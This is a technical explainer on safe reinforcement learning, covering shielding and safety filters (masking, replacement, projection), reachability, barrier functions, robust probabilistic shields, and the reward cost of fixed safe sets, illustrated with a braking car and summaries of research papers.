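$$(10 + 0.1a)^2 \le 10\,(11 - 0.005a)$$

which holds for accelerations up to about 4.77 m/s². The car may speed up quite hard for a tenth of a second because it can still brake afterwards.

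### What to do with an unsafe proposal

Suppose the car can accelerate at anything from −5 to 8 m/s² and the agent would choose 8, which is unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three ways to prevent this.

Masking limits the agent to accelerations of at most 4.77. With a finite list of actions, this is the pre-shield described earlier. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the agent's output from the full range to the safe range. For the car, this would map the range from −5 to 8 onto the range from −5 to 4.77, so an output of 8 would produce 4.77 and an output of 0 would produce gentle braking at 1.24. However, their version works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre. The largest safe range with the same centre as the car's full range runs from −1.77 to 4.77, which excludes hard braking, so the car would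 need a more flexible version.

Replacement executes a safe action instead of the unsafe one, as the basic post-shield does. The safe action can be a fixed fallback, such as full braking, or a random choice from the safe range. Replacement is the simplest method to build, because with a fixed fallback the designer needs only a safety test for the proposed action and one action that is always safe.

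Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal, here 4.77:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } a' \text{ being safe}$$

The method of Yun and colleagues, which kept a vehicle in its lane in the earlier example, works as follows.

Projection changes the agent's action as little as possible, but it can leave the agent in a worse position at the next step. After 0.1 seconds at 4.77 m/s², the car is exactly on the edge of the safe set, where full braking is its only safe action. If the filter had braked instead, the car could next have accelerated at up to 5.24 m/s². In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with very little choice. They also cite an argument by Fisac and co-authors that on real machines with an uncertain model, it is better to execute the action that leads furthest from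 danger than the safe action closest to the agent's proposal.

Replacement has a different drawback, a jerky behaviour that engineers call chattering. If the agent proposes 8 at every step, the car brakes for six steps until 8 becomes safe, accelerates for one step, then brakes again.

### Three ways to obtain the safe set

For the car, the safe set follows from one formula of school physics. Engineers use three main techniques for more complicated machines.

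Reachability analysis computes the set in advance. Let $g(s)$ be the safety margin in a state, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent acts as safely as possible and the environment does its worst:

$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\, g(s),\; \max_a \min_{s'} V(s') \Bigr\}$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the states that may follow action $a$. The car at 10 m/s with a gap of 12 metres has a safety value of 2 metres, because it would stop 2 metres from the wall if it braked now. The safe set consists of the states with a value of at least zero. A program solves the equation on a grid by repeated updates, much as it removes states round by round in a safety game. With 100 values per dimension, the grid needs 10,000 points for the car's two dimensions, but $10^{12}$ for six. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit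 at four dimensions.

A faster kind of reachability analysis tracks a simple shape that contains every state the machine could reach over the next few steps. It accepts an action if this shape contains no dangerous states and ends within states known to be safe. The computing time usually grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, but the method works only with certain shapes and may reject safe actions.

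A control barrier function is a formula $h(s)$ that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h(s)$$

Near the edge, $h$ is small, so the machine may approach only slowly. At the edge it may not go any further. For the car, one can use $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, which turns the condition into

$$a \le b\left(\frac{k\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

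With $h = 2$ and $v = 10$, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate if $k$ is 5 per second, and must brake at 4 m/s² or more if $k$ is 1. A small $k$ gives a smoother ride but forbids some safe actions. For many machines the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can find the nearest allowed action quickly. Finding a suitable $h$ is harder, especially if the obstacles move.

A predictive filter does its computing while the machine runs. At each step it searches for a plan that begins with an action close to the proposed one and ends, within a fixed number of steps, in a state where the machine can stay safe, such as standing still. It executes the plan's first action or, if it finds no plan, continues with the rest of the last plan it found, which is still safe. The car needs 20 steps to stop from 10 m/s, so a filter that plans only ten steps ahead can't find a complete stop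 from above 5 m/s and would forbid higher speeds even with a kilometre of free road.

All three techniques need a model of the machine and a limit on how far outside disturbances can push it. If wind gusts could be arbitrarily strong, even rarely, there might be no state from which a drone is certain to stay safe, and the safe set would be empty.

### What projection does to Q-learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that an agent that learns $Q(s,a)$ for the actions it executes can miss the best safe action if it picks the action with the highest value and then projects it when it is unsafe. This can happen even if the values are correct for every safe action.

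Suppose the car is about to turn into a side road before the wall, and another car is about to do the same. Accelerating at 8 would put it in front, which is worth 10. Holding its speed would put it behind, which is worth 6. At 4.77 both cars would arrive together and have to stop, which is worth 2. Projection turns 8 into 4.77, so the agent gets 2 when it could have got 6 by holding its speed.

The remedy of Gros and colleagues is to look for the highest value among the safe actions alone:

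$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

The maximum in the Q-learning update must be restricted to safe actions too. With a finite list of actions, this means masking the unsafe ones, while with continuous actions the agent has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. The restriction also prevents errors from value estimates that aren't based on data, such as the network's value of 10 for accelerating at 8, because the agent never executes unsafe actions.

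The mistake also disappears if the learner records the proposal together with what followed. The value of proposing 8 then falls to 2, and the agent learns to propose holding its speed.

### Why the learner can get stuck

Most algorithms for continuous actions train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from each action. The algorithm calculates which small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, then adjusts the actor to move its action in that direction.

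A projection interferes with this calculation because a small change in the proposal may change the executed action differently or not at all. For an actor that outputs a single action, Gros and colleagues prove that the correct gradient contains an additional matrix $M$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a A(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the actor's parameters, $J$ for the expected return with the filter in place, and $A$ for the reward advantage of the executed action $a$, as in CPO. The matrix $M$ is the derivative of the projection. If the agent controls acceleration and steering, and only the acceleration exceeds its limit, then

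$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the update changes the steering and ignores the acceleration. An algorithm that leaves out $M$ generally follows a biased gradient.

The correct gradient also has a problem. Suppose the best acceleration is 2, but the actor proposes 7. The filter reduces this to 4.77, as it does proposals of 5, 6 or 8, so they all earn the same return. The gradient is therefore zero, and the actor keeps proposing 7. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. The biased gradient would work better in this example, because the return rises as the executed acceleration falls from 4.77, so the gradient would lower the proposal from 7.

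Replacing unsafe actions with a fixed fallback has the same problem, since every unsafe proposal leads to full braking. Continuous masking mostly avoids this by rescaling the agent's output, so different outputs lead to different accelerations unless only one safe action is left.

Other actors choose at random. Suppose such an actor draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 2. About 73% of them exceed 4.77, and the projection turns these into exactly 4.77. The usual gradient formula needs the probability density of the executed action, which doesn't exist at 4.77 because that single value has positive probability. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is still correct if the algorithm uses the density of the original proposal, say 7, together with the advantage of the executed action. Randomness also makes aliasing less harmful, because the other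 27% of proposals are safe and the learner finds out from them that lower accelerations earn more reward.

### Filtering the environment or the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of connecting a projection to the learner. The first treats the projection as part of the environment, so the critic learns the values of proposed actions and the learning algorithm stays the same. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy, so the critic learns the values of executed actions and the algorithm calculates gradients through the projection.

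The highest achievable return is provably the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. For algorithms with a random actor and a critic that scores states instead of actions, such as A2C, even the individual updates are identical. For algorithms with a deterministic actor, such as TD3, the choice changes the effect of aliasing, where several unsafe proposals are projected to the same safe action. If the filter is part of the environment, the small errors of a learned critic may give the actor a nonzero gradient across these proposals, where a perfect critic would be flat. If the filter is part of the policy, the derivative of the projection is zero in that direction, so the actor gets no gradient there however accurate the critic is.

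The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r - w\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.5, the penalty is about 2.5 for a proposal of 7 and about 0.03 for a proposal of 5, so the critic's value estimate now rises towards the safe range. A policy that proposes only safe actions incurs no penalty, so the best safe policy is still the best. But an actor that adds random noise to its proposals will sometimes incur a penalty if it operates near the limit, and this can make it too cautious.

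A penalty in the reward can't help if the filter is part of the policy, because the derivative is still zero. Earlier work added the squared correction directly to the actor's loss, which pulls proposals back to the edge of the safe range but no further. Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic that predicts the total of all future corrections. The actor can learn from it to avoid situations that lead to later corrections, and its proposals can move into the interior of the safe range.

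### Experiments with the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues ran the first comparison of masking, replacement and projection. The two tasks were keeping a pendulum upright and making a simulated drone, confined to a vertical plane, hover at a fixed point. All three methods used the same safe set, a controlled-invariant set that allows for bounded disturbances. The researchers combined each method with five learning algorithms and trained every combination ten times.

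No filtered agent left the safe set, but the unfiltered agents still did after they had finished learning. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward of the three methods and needed the fewest interventions. Projection did worse, and small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation problem without a solution. The researchers therefore advised against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

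The results depended heavily on what the learner recorded. With a penalty for each correction, agents using either replacement or projection earned more reward than the average unfiltered agent. Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO. PPO assumes its data come from its current policy, and a random replacement is often far from any action that policy would choose.

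These results are weak evidence about harder tasks. In both tasks, the safe states surround the position that earns the most reward, so safety and performance seldom conflict. Taking a random safe action reduces reward only slightly there, but it could reduce it much more for a robot that has to pass through a narrow gap.

Markgraf and colleagues tested four tasks, two of which involve more conflict. In one, an agent has to take the shortest path past obstacles. In the other, it has to keep a building near a set temperature while spending little on electricity. The remaining two are again a pendulum and a drone. The researchers trained each version seven times and reported results for the best of four penalty weights.

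With TD3 and no remedy for aliasing, the filter clearly did better in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With the remedies, at least one version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. With A2C, both placements gave the same results, as the theory predicts. The penalty helped A2C on three tasks and slightly reduced its return on the obstacle course, where the best path runs along the safety limit.

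### A filter that costs no reward in the end

A filter could also exclude the best policy, which is a separate problem from slow learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't exclude the best policy.

Their filter is a function $\phi$ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. They call it perfect if it always returns an action that is certain to keep the agent in the maximal safe set, and returns the proposal unchanged whenever the proposal already does so. The agent learns in a filtered MDP, in which the filter is part of the environment:

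$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a) = P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)) \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

The theorem has three parts. First, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP. Third, if a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest return in the filtered MDP, then its return when run through the same filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest return of any policy that never fails.

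The first part follows directly from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP. For the third, let $V(s)$ now stand for the highest expected return from a state. In the filtered MDP it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \bigl\{\, r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \,\bigr\}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the executed action. As $a$ runs through all the actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones, some of them more than once. Counting an action twice doesn't change a maximum, so the right-hand side equals

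$$\max_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \bigl\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \,\bigr\}$$

This is the equation for the best safe policy. Discounting gives it only one bounded solution, so the two highest returns are equal. For the car, every proposal above 4.77 duplicates an action already available.

The argument doesn't depend on how the filter changes an unsafe action, so projection and full braking lead to the same optimum, although one may be much easier to learn with. But it requires the filter's correction to depend only on the current state and proposed action. A predictive filter that falls back on its previous plan violates this condition unless the designer includes the plan in the state.

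### Was this the first proof?

A 2015 theorem by Wen and colleagues already gives much the same result for finite games. Both results hold because the restriction excludes no safe policy. Oh and colleagues don't cite the earlier paper, and write that they prove their result "for the first time".

The new theorem extends the old one to continuous states and actions, and to agents that propose unsafe actions which are then corrected. Its objective is the average return instead of the worst-case return, although safety must still hold in the worst case. Markgraf and colleagues had already proved that filtering the environment and filtering the policy have the same optimum. Their proof takes the set of safe actions as given and doesn't require it to be the largest possible.

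### What a less than perfect filter loses

The theorem compares the filtered agent only with the best policy that never fails. Policies with a small risk of failure may earn much more reward, as the drone's high route did. So a designer who accepts a risk threshold above zero can't conclude that a perfect filter won't reduce the reward.

It also needs the exact maximal safe set. With a smaller controlled-invariant set, the same proof shows only that the agent can find the best policy the filter allows. Suppose the car may drive at up to 10 m/s and should stop at the wall as soon as possible. With the filter for a wet road, it has to start braking 16.7 metres before the wall and takes 3.33 seconds from there. With the maximal set, it can drive another 6.7 metres before braking fully, and takes 2.67 seconds from the same point. More training can't recover the 0.67-second difference. Barrier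 functions with a small $k$ and predictive filters with a short horizon can cause similar losses.

Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. An actor stuck proposing 7 doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees convergence only for algorithms that would converge without the filter and still explore enough with it. Convergence proofs exist for tabular Q-learning, but generally not for large neural networks.

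### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested filters on two tasks in which a small simulated car drives inside a square wall. In the first, Goal, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars. In the second, Circle, it gets more reward for driving faster and staying closer to a circle. The car observes 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle. They say the exact method for computing the maximal safe set works only up to six dimensions, so they trained neural networks to estimate the safety value of each state and provide a fallback policy that steers away from danger.

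They built two filters from these networks, and both replace unsafe actions. One checks the estimated safety value and switches to the fallback policy if the value is too low. The other simulates the car taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy for up to 100 steps. It allows the action only if the simulated car nearly stops without hitting anything, since a parked car is safe in these tasks.

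The comparison included CPO and the learning algorithm SAC without a filter. For unfiltered SAC, a collision only ended the episode. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

The filter with simulation had no violations in any run. The filter with estimated values had some, because its estimates contain errors, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In Goal, both filtered agents reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO's return was lower within the 100,000 steps but caught up when the researchers trained it to convergence. In Circle, the agent with the simulation filter learned much faster than the others and finished with a higher return. The researchers suggest this is because fast driving near the wall leads to many collisions, and an agent that can't collide spends that time on useful driving.

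These results show that an approximate filter can work well, but they don't test the theorem, because neither filter is perfect. The simulation filter rejects a safe action whenever the learned fallback policy fails to stop the car in time, even if a better policy could have. Its lack of failures also depends on a simulator that predicts the car's movements exactly, which no model of a real car does.

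The filters also had the advantage of a safety policy trained beforehand for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the agents needed to learn the tasks. The safety policy presumably had collisions during this training, and the comparison doesn't count them. A designer who trains many policies for the same car among the same obstacles has to train the safety policy only once.

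## Guarantees when the model of the environment is uncertain

When researchers call a method provably safe, they mean they have proved that the agent stays safe if the real environment behaves like their model of it. They can only check whether it does by observing the environment. Four kinds of error can make an agent unsafe even when the proof is correct.

| What is wrong | Example | Do the methods below address it? |
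|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The janitor turns left twice as often as the model assumes | Yes |
| Missing states or moves | The janitor can also walk diagonally | Only in part |
| Sensing | The robot's camera misses the janitor in the dark | No |
| The safety rule | The rule forbids hitting the janitor but not his ladder | No |

These methods estimate the probabilities from data and allow for errors in the estimates. They also assume that the environment doesn't change, so they would have to start estimating again if the janitor got a new route. Data about how things move can't reveal a rule that the designers forgot to write down.

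### How many trials it takes to allow an action

Suppose a robot has tried an action 1,000 times and ended up in a bad state 20 times. The observed failure rate is 2%, but the true probability may be higher, because the robot may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits how lucky. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rate observed in $N$ independent trials differs from the true probability by at most

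$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For 99% confidence and 1,000 trials, this margin is 5.15 percentage points, so the true probability could be as high as 7.15%. A shield with a threshold of 5% has to block the action. If the robot had tried it 2,944 times with the same failure rate, the margin would be 3 points, and the shield could allow the action because the estimate of its risk would be more precise, even though the action would be no safer.

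Halving the margin takes four times as many trials, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 43% more. The small increase helps because a model contains many probabilities, and the guarantee requires every estimate to be within its margin. The usual solution is to divide the permitted error $\delta$ equally among the estimates. With 1,000 probabilities and 99% confidence in the whole model, the robot would need about 6,800 trials of this action instead of 2,944.

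Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary for rare events. The margin is the same for an observed rate of 2% as for one of 50%, although rates near 2% vary much less from sample to sample. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. For 20 failures in 1,000 trials, its upper limit at 99% confidence is about 3.4%, so the shield could allow the action. Even 7 failures in 350 trials would be enough to allow it.

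### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the risk budget described earlier to models with uncertain probabilities. For each state and action, their model contains a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state. The lowest probability of failure that the agent can guarantee is then

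$$V(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')$$

with $V(s) = 1$ for bad states. The agent again chooses action probabilities $d(a)$ and declares risk budgets $q_a(s')$ for the states that could follow, but the shield now checks the budgets against the worst distribution in each set:

$$\sum_a d(a) \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,q_a(s') \;\le\; q$$

In the earlier two-branch example, the agent had a budget of 0.5 and could declare 1 for the left branch and 0 for the right, because chance sent it each way with probability 0.5. Suppose we know from the data only that the probability of going left is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case this declaration averages 0.6, so the shield rejects it. If the agent declares 0 for the right branch, it can declare at most 0.83 for the left. It can still declare 0.5 for each branch, since the average is then 0.5 whatever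 the probabilities are.

Uncertainty has a larger effect in long runs. Suppose a route has 20 steps, each of which fails with probability 0.001, but we can prove from the data only that the probability is below 0.01. The true risk of the route is 2%, while the worst-case risk is 18%.

The method has three steps:

1. Try every action in every state many times in a simulator, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each next state.
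2. Compute a safe upper bound on $V$ for the model with these intervals, and build the shield from it.
3. Train the agent with the shield switched on.

If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy that the shield accepts keeps the probability of failure within the threshold, from the first training run. The shield gives up almost none of the reward available to policies that are safe for every model in the set. However, it can exclude a policy that is safe in the real environment but unsafe under the worst-case model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the reward lost this way, and the loss shrinks as more data are collected.

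The confidence level and the safety threshold are separate allowances for failure. With 95% confidence and a threshold of 0.01, there is up to a 5% chance that the data are misleading, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. Together, the two allowances guarantee only that a given run fails with a probability of at most 6%. Misleading data would affect every run, so many runs could fail in a row.

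Intervals alone don't solve the problem of missing moves. If the janitor has not walked diagonally in 1,000 trials, the 99% interval for the probability of that move still reaches up to 0.53%. The designer has to know which moves are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible move. If an action has always led to the same next state, ruling out any other outcome with 99% confidence takes 528 trials for an assumed minimum of 1% and 5,296 for 0.1%. A move that is rarer than the assumed minimum can go unnoticed and invalidate the guarantee.

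The experiments covered two versions of each of three tasks: video streaming, a grid with bombs, and PAC-MAN. Each shield had an overall confidence of 95% and used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the robust shields with one that treated the observed rates as exact. That shield often broke the safety threshold with small and medium samples. For example, an action that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never failing in ten samples, and the shield would then assign it no risk.

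The robust shields stayed within the threshold. With few samples, the reward was lower, and on a slippery version of PAC-MAN the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. With enough samples, the reward came close to that of a shield with the true probabilities. However, the safety measurements are rough because each evaluation used only 15 runs. An agent that fails in 5% of its runs has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure.

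The bigger limitation is that step 1 requires trying even the dangerous actions in every state before the shield exists. This is harmless in a simulator, but then the intervals describe the simulator and not the real robot.

### Shielding from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the data already exist, for instance as records of how people or an older program operated a machine. Offline reinforcement learning uses such records to find a better policy without any new trials. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from the same records. The designer has to supply the bad states, the target states and the list of possible moves, but no probabilities. The method then works as follows:

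1. Count how often each action led to each next state, and use Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each estimated probability.
2. For each action, compute the worst-case probability that the agent will not reach a target safely, assuming that it acts as well as possible afterwards.
3. Allow the action if this probability is below a threshold $\theta$.
4. Improve the old policy using only allowed actions. Where the records contain too few examples of an action, keep the old policy's probability for it. If the shield forbids an action, share its probability among the allowed ones.

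The experiments used a confidence of 90%. With at least this confidence, every allowed action leaves the agent able to keep its risk within $\theta$ from that point on. Like the fixed limit on each action discussed earlier, this guarantee ignores risks the agent has already taken, so it doesn't bound the risk of a whole run.

The theorem also assumes that every state has an allowed action. When a state has none, the shield allows the action that looks safest and any others that look almost as safe. States like this are probably common when data are scarce. One of the test tasks, Frozen Lake, is a slippery grid with 64 cells, four actions and holes to avoid. If each move has three possible outcomes, a margin of 0.1 requires about 480 observations of each action in each cell.

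Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most with small datasets, and the unshielded agents mostly caught up with large ones. On Frozen Lake with little data, neither group reached the goal, but the shielded agents learned to stay away from the holes while the unshielded agents took unsafe actions. The largest task was a version of PAC-MAN with 118,000 states and a threshold of 0.01. On this task, the average of the ten worst shielded policies was better than the average of all the unshielded policies at every dataset size.

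Much of this benefit came with small datasets, where the theorem guarantees least because the intervals are wide. Preferring the action that looks safest in the worst case seems to help even without a guarantee. However, on some tasks, the old policy with the shield applied got worse as the dataset grew, because narrower intervals let more of its risky actions pass the fixed threshold.

### When the shield blocks the data

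An agent that learns in the real world has to collect its data while the shield is on. With Hoeffding's inequality and a 5% threshold, the shield blocks the earlier action that failed in 20 of 1,000 trials. The robot then can't collect more data on that action, so the shield blocks it permanently. With 1,944 more trials at the same failure rate, the shield would have allowed it.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem when they let an agent learn a model, a shield and a policy together. They point out that a shield based on the worst case treats an action that is known to be risky in the same way as one about which there is too little data. The designer supplies the possible moves and the bad states, and the agent starts without any data. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

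1. Estimate an interval for each transition probability from all the data so far.
2. Compute a shield that allows an action if the agent can then keep its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps to at most 0.05. If no action qualifies, allow those close to the safest one.
3. Let the agent learn by Q-learning for 1,000 runs and record every transition. On 5% of the steps, take a random action from the full list, including the ones the shield blocks.

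The random actions prevent the agent from getting stuck, but they also cause failures. If a state has four actions, the robot tries each blocked action on 1.25% of its visits. It would need about 156,000 visits to collect the missing 1,944 trials, and about 39 of these trials would fail. It would try an action just as often if that action failed half the time.

Safety during training is therefore not guaranteed. The designer can use Hoeffding's inequality to give the intervals a confidence level, but the default is a faster estimate that is certain to be right only in the limit.

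Brorholt and colleagues also tried exploring only among the allowed actions. The agent then tended to stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and on two of five tasks it missed better ones. A shield can also judge each action by its best case. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it until the data show that it is too dangerous. The agent learns more with the optimistic shield but has more accidents.

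Each experiment was repeated 100 times. The table shows how the results on two tasks depended on how far ahead the shield looked. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. In Gravity, it earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Unsafe runs |
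|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

On Crossroads, looking 50 steps ahead was no better than looking 6 steps ahead, because the agent took the risky road either way. On Gravity, each increase in the number of steps made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% threshold. The other aircraft moved at random, so the agent needed more data to learn its behaviour, and the shield mostly fell back on the actions that looked safest.

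Updating the shield more often didn't always help either. On a task in which an ant has to get around a predator, updating every 250 runs led to a reward of −10.74 and 9.7% unsafe runs, compared with 6.17 and 3.7% with updates every 1,500 runs. But on a task with sinkholes, updating every 500 runs gave a much higher reward than updating every 1,000 (84.78 against 57.05) and was only slightly less safe. An update changes which actions are available, so the agent may have to relearn part of its policy.

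### Growing a safe set from a safe start

The blocked action stays blocked because the robot can learn about it only by trying it. But if similar actions have similar risks, the robot can learn about the blocked action by trying permitted actions that resemble it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in its SafeOpt algorithm. One application was spinal cord stimulation, where a therapist looks for the most effective setting without hurting the patient.

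SafeOpt starts from a few settings known to be safe. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, to compute upper and lower bounds on the result of every setting, and tries only settings whose lower bound is above the safety limit. From these, it chooses among maximisers, which might be the best setting, and expanders, which might show that further settings are safe (*Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, 2022).

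Suppose a patient's comfort score must not fall below 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the score changes by at most 2 points per notch of a dial and that measurements are exact. Setting 3 has a score of 5, so settings 1 to 5 must be safe. The therapist tries setting 5 and measures a score of 4, which proves that 6 and 7 are safe. If setting 7 then scores 1, setting 8 can't be proven safe, so the search goes no higher. SafeOpt would never try setting 10, even if it were comfortable and the most effective setting.

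For this reason, Sui and colleagues prove convergence only to the best setting the algorithm can reach under the safety constraint. Their problem is also simpler than a robot's, because a trial doesn't move the patient into a different state. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives this as the reason such algorithms are simpler and have stronger guarantees than algorithms for safe exploration in MDPs.

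Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, do something similar for agents that move between states. They assume that the transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i(s,a)\,\nu_i(s')$$

where the designer knows the features $\phi_i$ and the agent has to learn the weights $\nu_i$. Every observed move provides information about the weights, and therefore about all the other states and actions with similar features.

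The goal is a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for $N$ steps with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is a weaker version of the controlled-invariant sets for known dynamics. For $N = 1$, the program finds a candidate like this:

1. Start with all the states that the safety rule permits.
2. For each state and action, estimate by linear regression the probability that the agent stays in the set, and subtract a margin that is larger where there are few similar data.
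3. Drop every state in which no action reaches $1-\varepsilon$ after the subtraction. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The set shrinks as it does in the safety game. But the program has compared many sets using the same data, so the final one may look safe by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore test it once on fresh data from independent runs. If every state passes again, the set has the required property with the chosen confidence. Each later update of the shield needs its own fresh data. Until the first update, the agent relies on a smaller safe set that the designer must supply.

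With $N = 1$, the limit applies to each step separately, so the risk adds up over a long run, just as it adds up over training when the threshold applies to each run.

The shield was tested on a version of Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The learning algorithms DQN and SARSA each had 30 training runs with the shield and 30 without it.

| Algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step, without / with shield | Runs that reached the goal, without / with shield |
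|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 / 30 | 23 / 28 |
| SARSA | 9 / 30 | 23 / 20 |

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that SARSA reached the goal less often because the shield restricted the fast driving that the climb requires. The proof doesn't cover these runs, since the program used a hand-tuned margin instead of the theoretical one. The car's motion is also deterministic, so the test shows that the shield can learn where the car will go, but not how well it estimates a probability of failure.

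## What it costs to fix the safe set before the objective is known

A safe set fixed before learning starts may exclude the policy that turns out to earn the most reward. The two-branch example of Heck and colleagues can be used to illustrate how much reward may be lost. A random transition takes the agent left or right with equal probability, each branch offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the threshold is 0.5. The original example has no rewards, so the rewards and calculations below were added for illustration and are not published results.

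Suppose the fatal action gives a reward of 3 on the left and 5 on the right, just before the run fails, and the safe actions give none.

| What the agent does | Probability of failure | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only safe actions (zero tolerance) | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a fixed set that allows the fatal action on the left | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Uses a fixed set that allows each fatal action half the time | 0.5 | 2 |
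| Follows the best policy within the threshold (fatal on the right only) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ignores safety | 1 | 4 |

The threshold itself reduces reward by 1.5, the difference between the last two rows. The two fixed sets reduce it by up to 1 more without being any safer, because the designer had to choose one before knowing that the right branch gives more reward.

### The price of choosing blind

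Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, call this second loss the policy regret. If $F$ is the set of all policies that meet the safety requirement and $\mathcal{S}$ is the smaller set in which the agent learns, the regret for a reward function $r$ is

$$\max_{\pi \in F} J_r(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} J_r(\pi)$$

Suppose the fatal actions pay $r_L$ and $r_R$, which may each lie anywhere from 0 to $R$. The designer allows the fatal action with probability up to $p$ on the left and $1-p$ on the right. The best policy spends all the permitted risk on the better branch and earns $\max(r_L, r_R)/2$. In the fixed set, the agent earns at most $(p\,r_L + (1-p)\,r_R)/2$. It therefore loses

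$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(r_L - r_R) \;\text{ if the left pays more,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(r_R - r_L) \;\text{ if the right pays more.}$$

The loss is largest when one fatal action gives reward $R$ and the other gives none. The designer doesn't know which one that will be, so the worst-case loss is $\frac{R}{2}\max(p, 1-p)$. The best choice is $p = \frac12$, which makes the worst-case loss $R/4$, half the reward of the best policy.

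Splitting the risk evenly helps only in the worst case. If the two rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and $R$, the best policy earns $R/3$ on average, while an agent restricted to the fixed set earns $R/4$ on average for any value of $p$.

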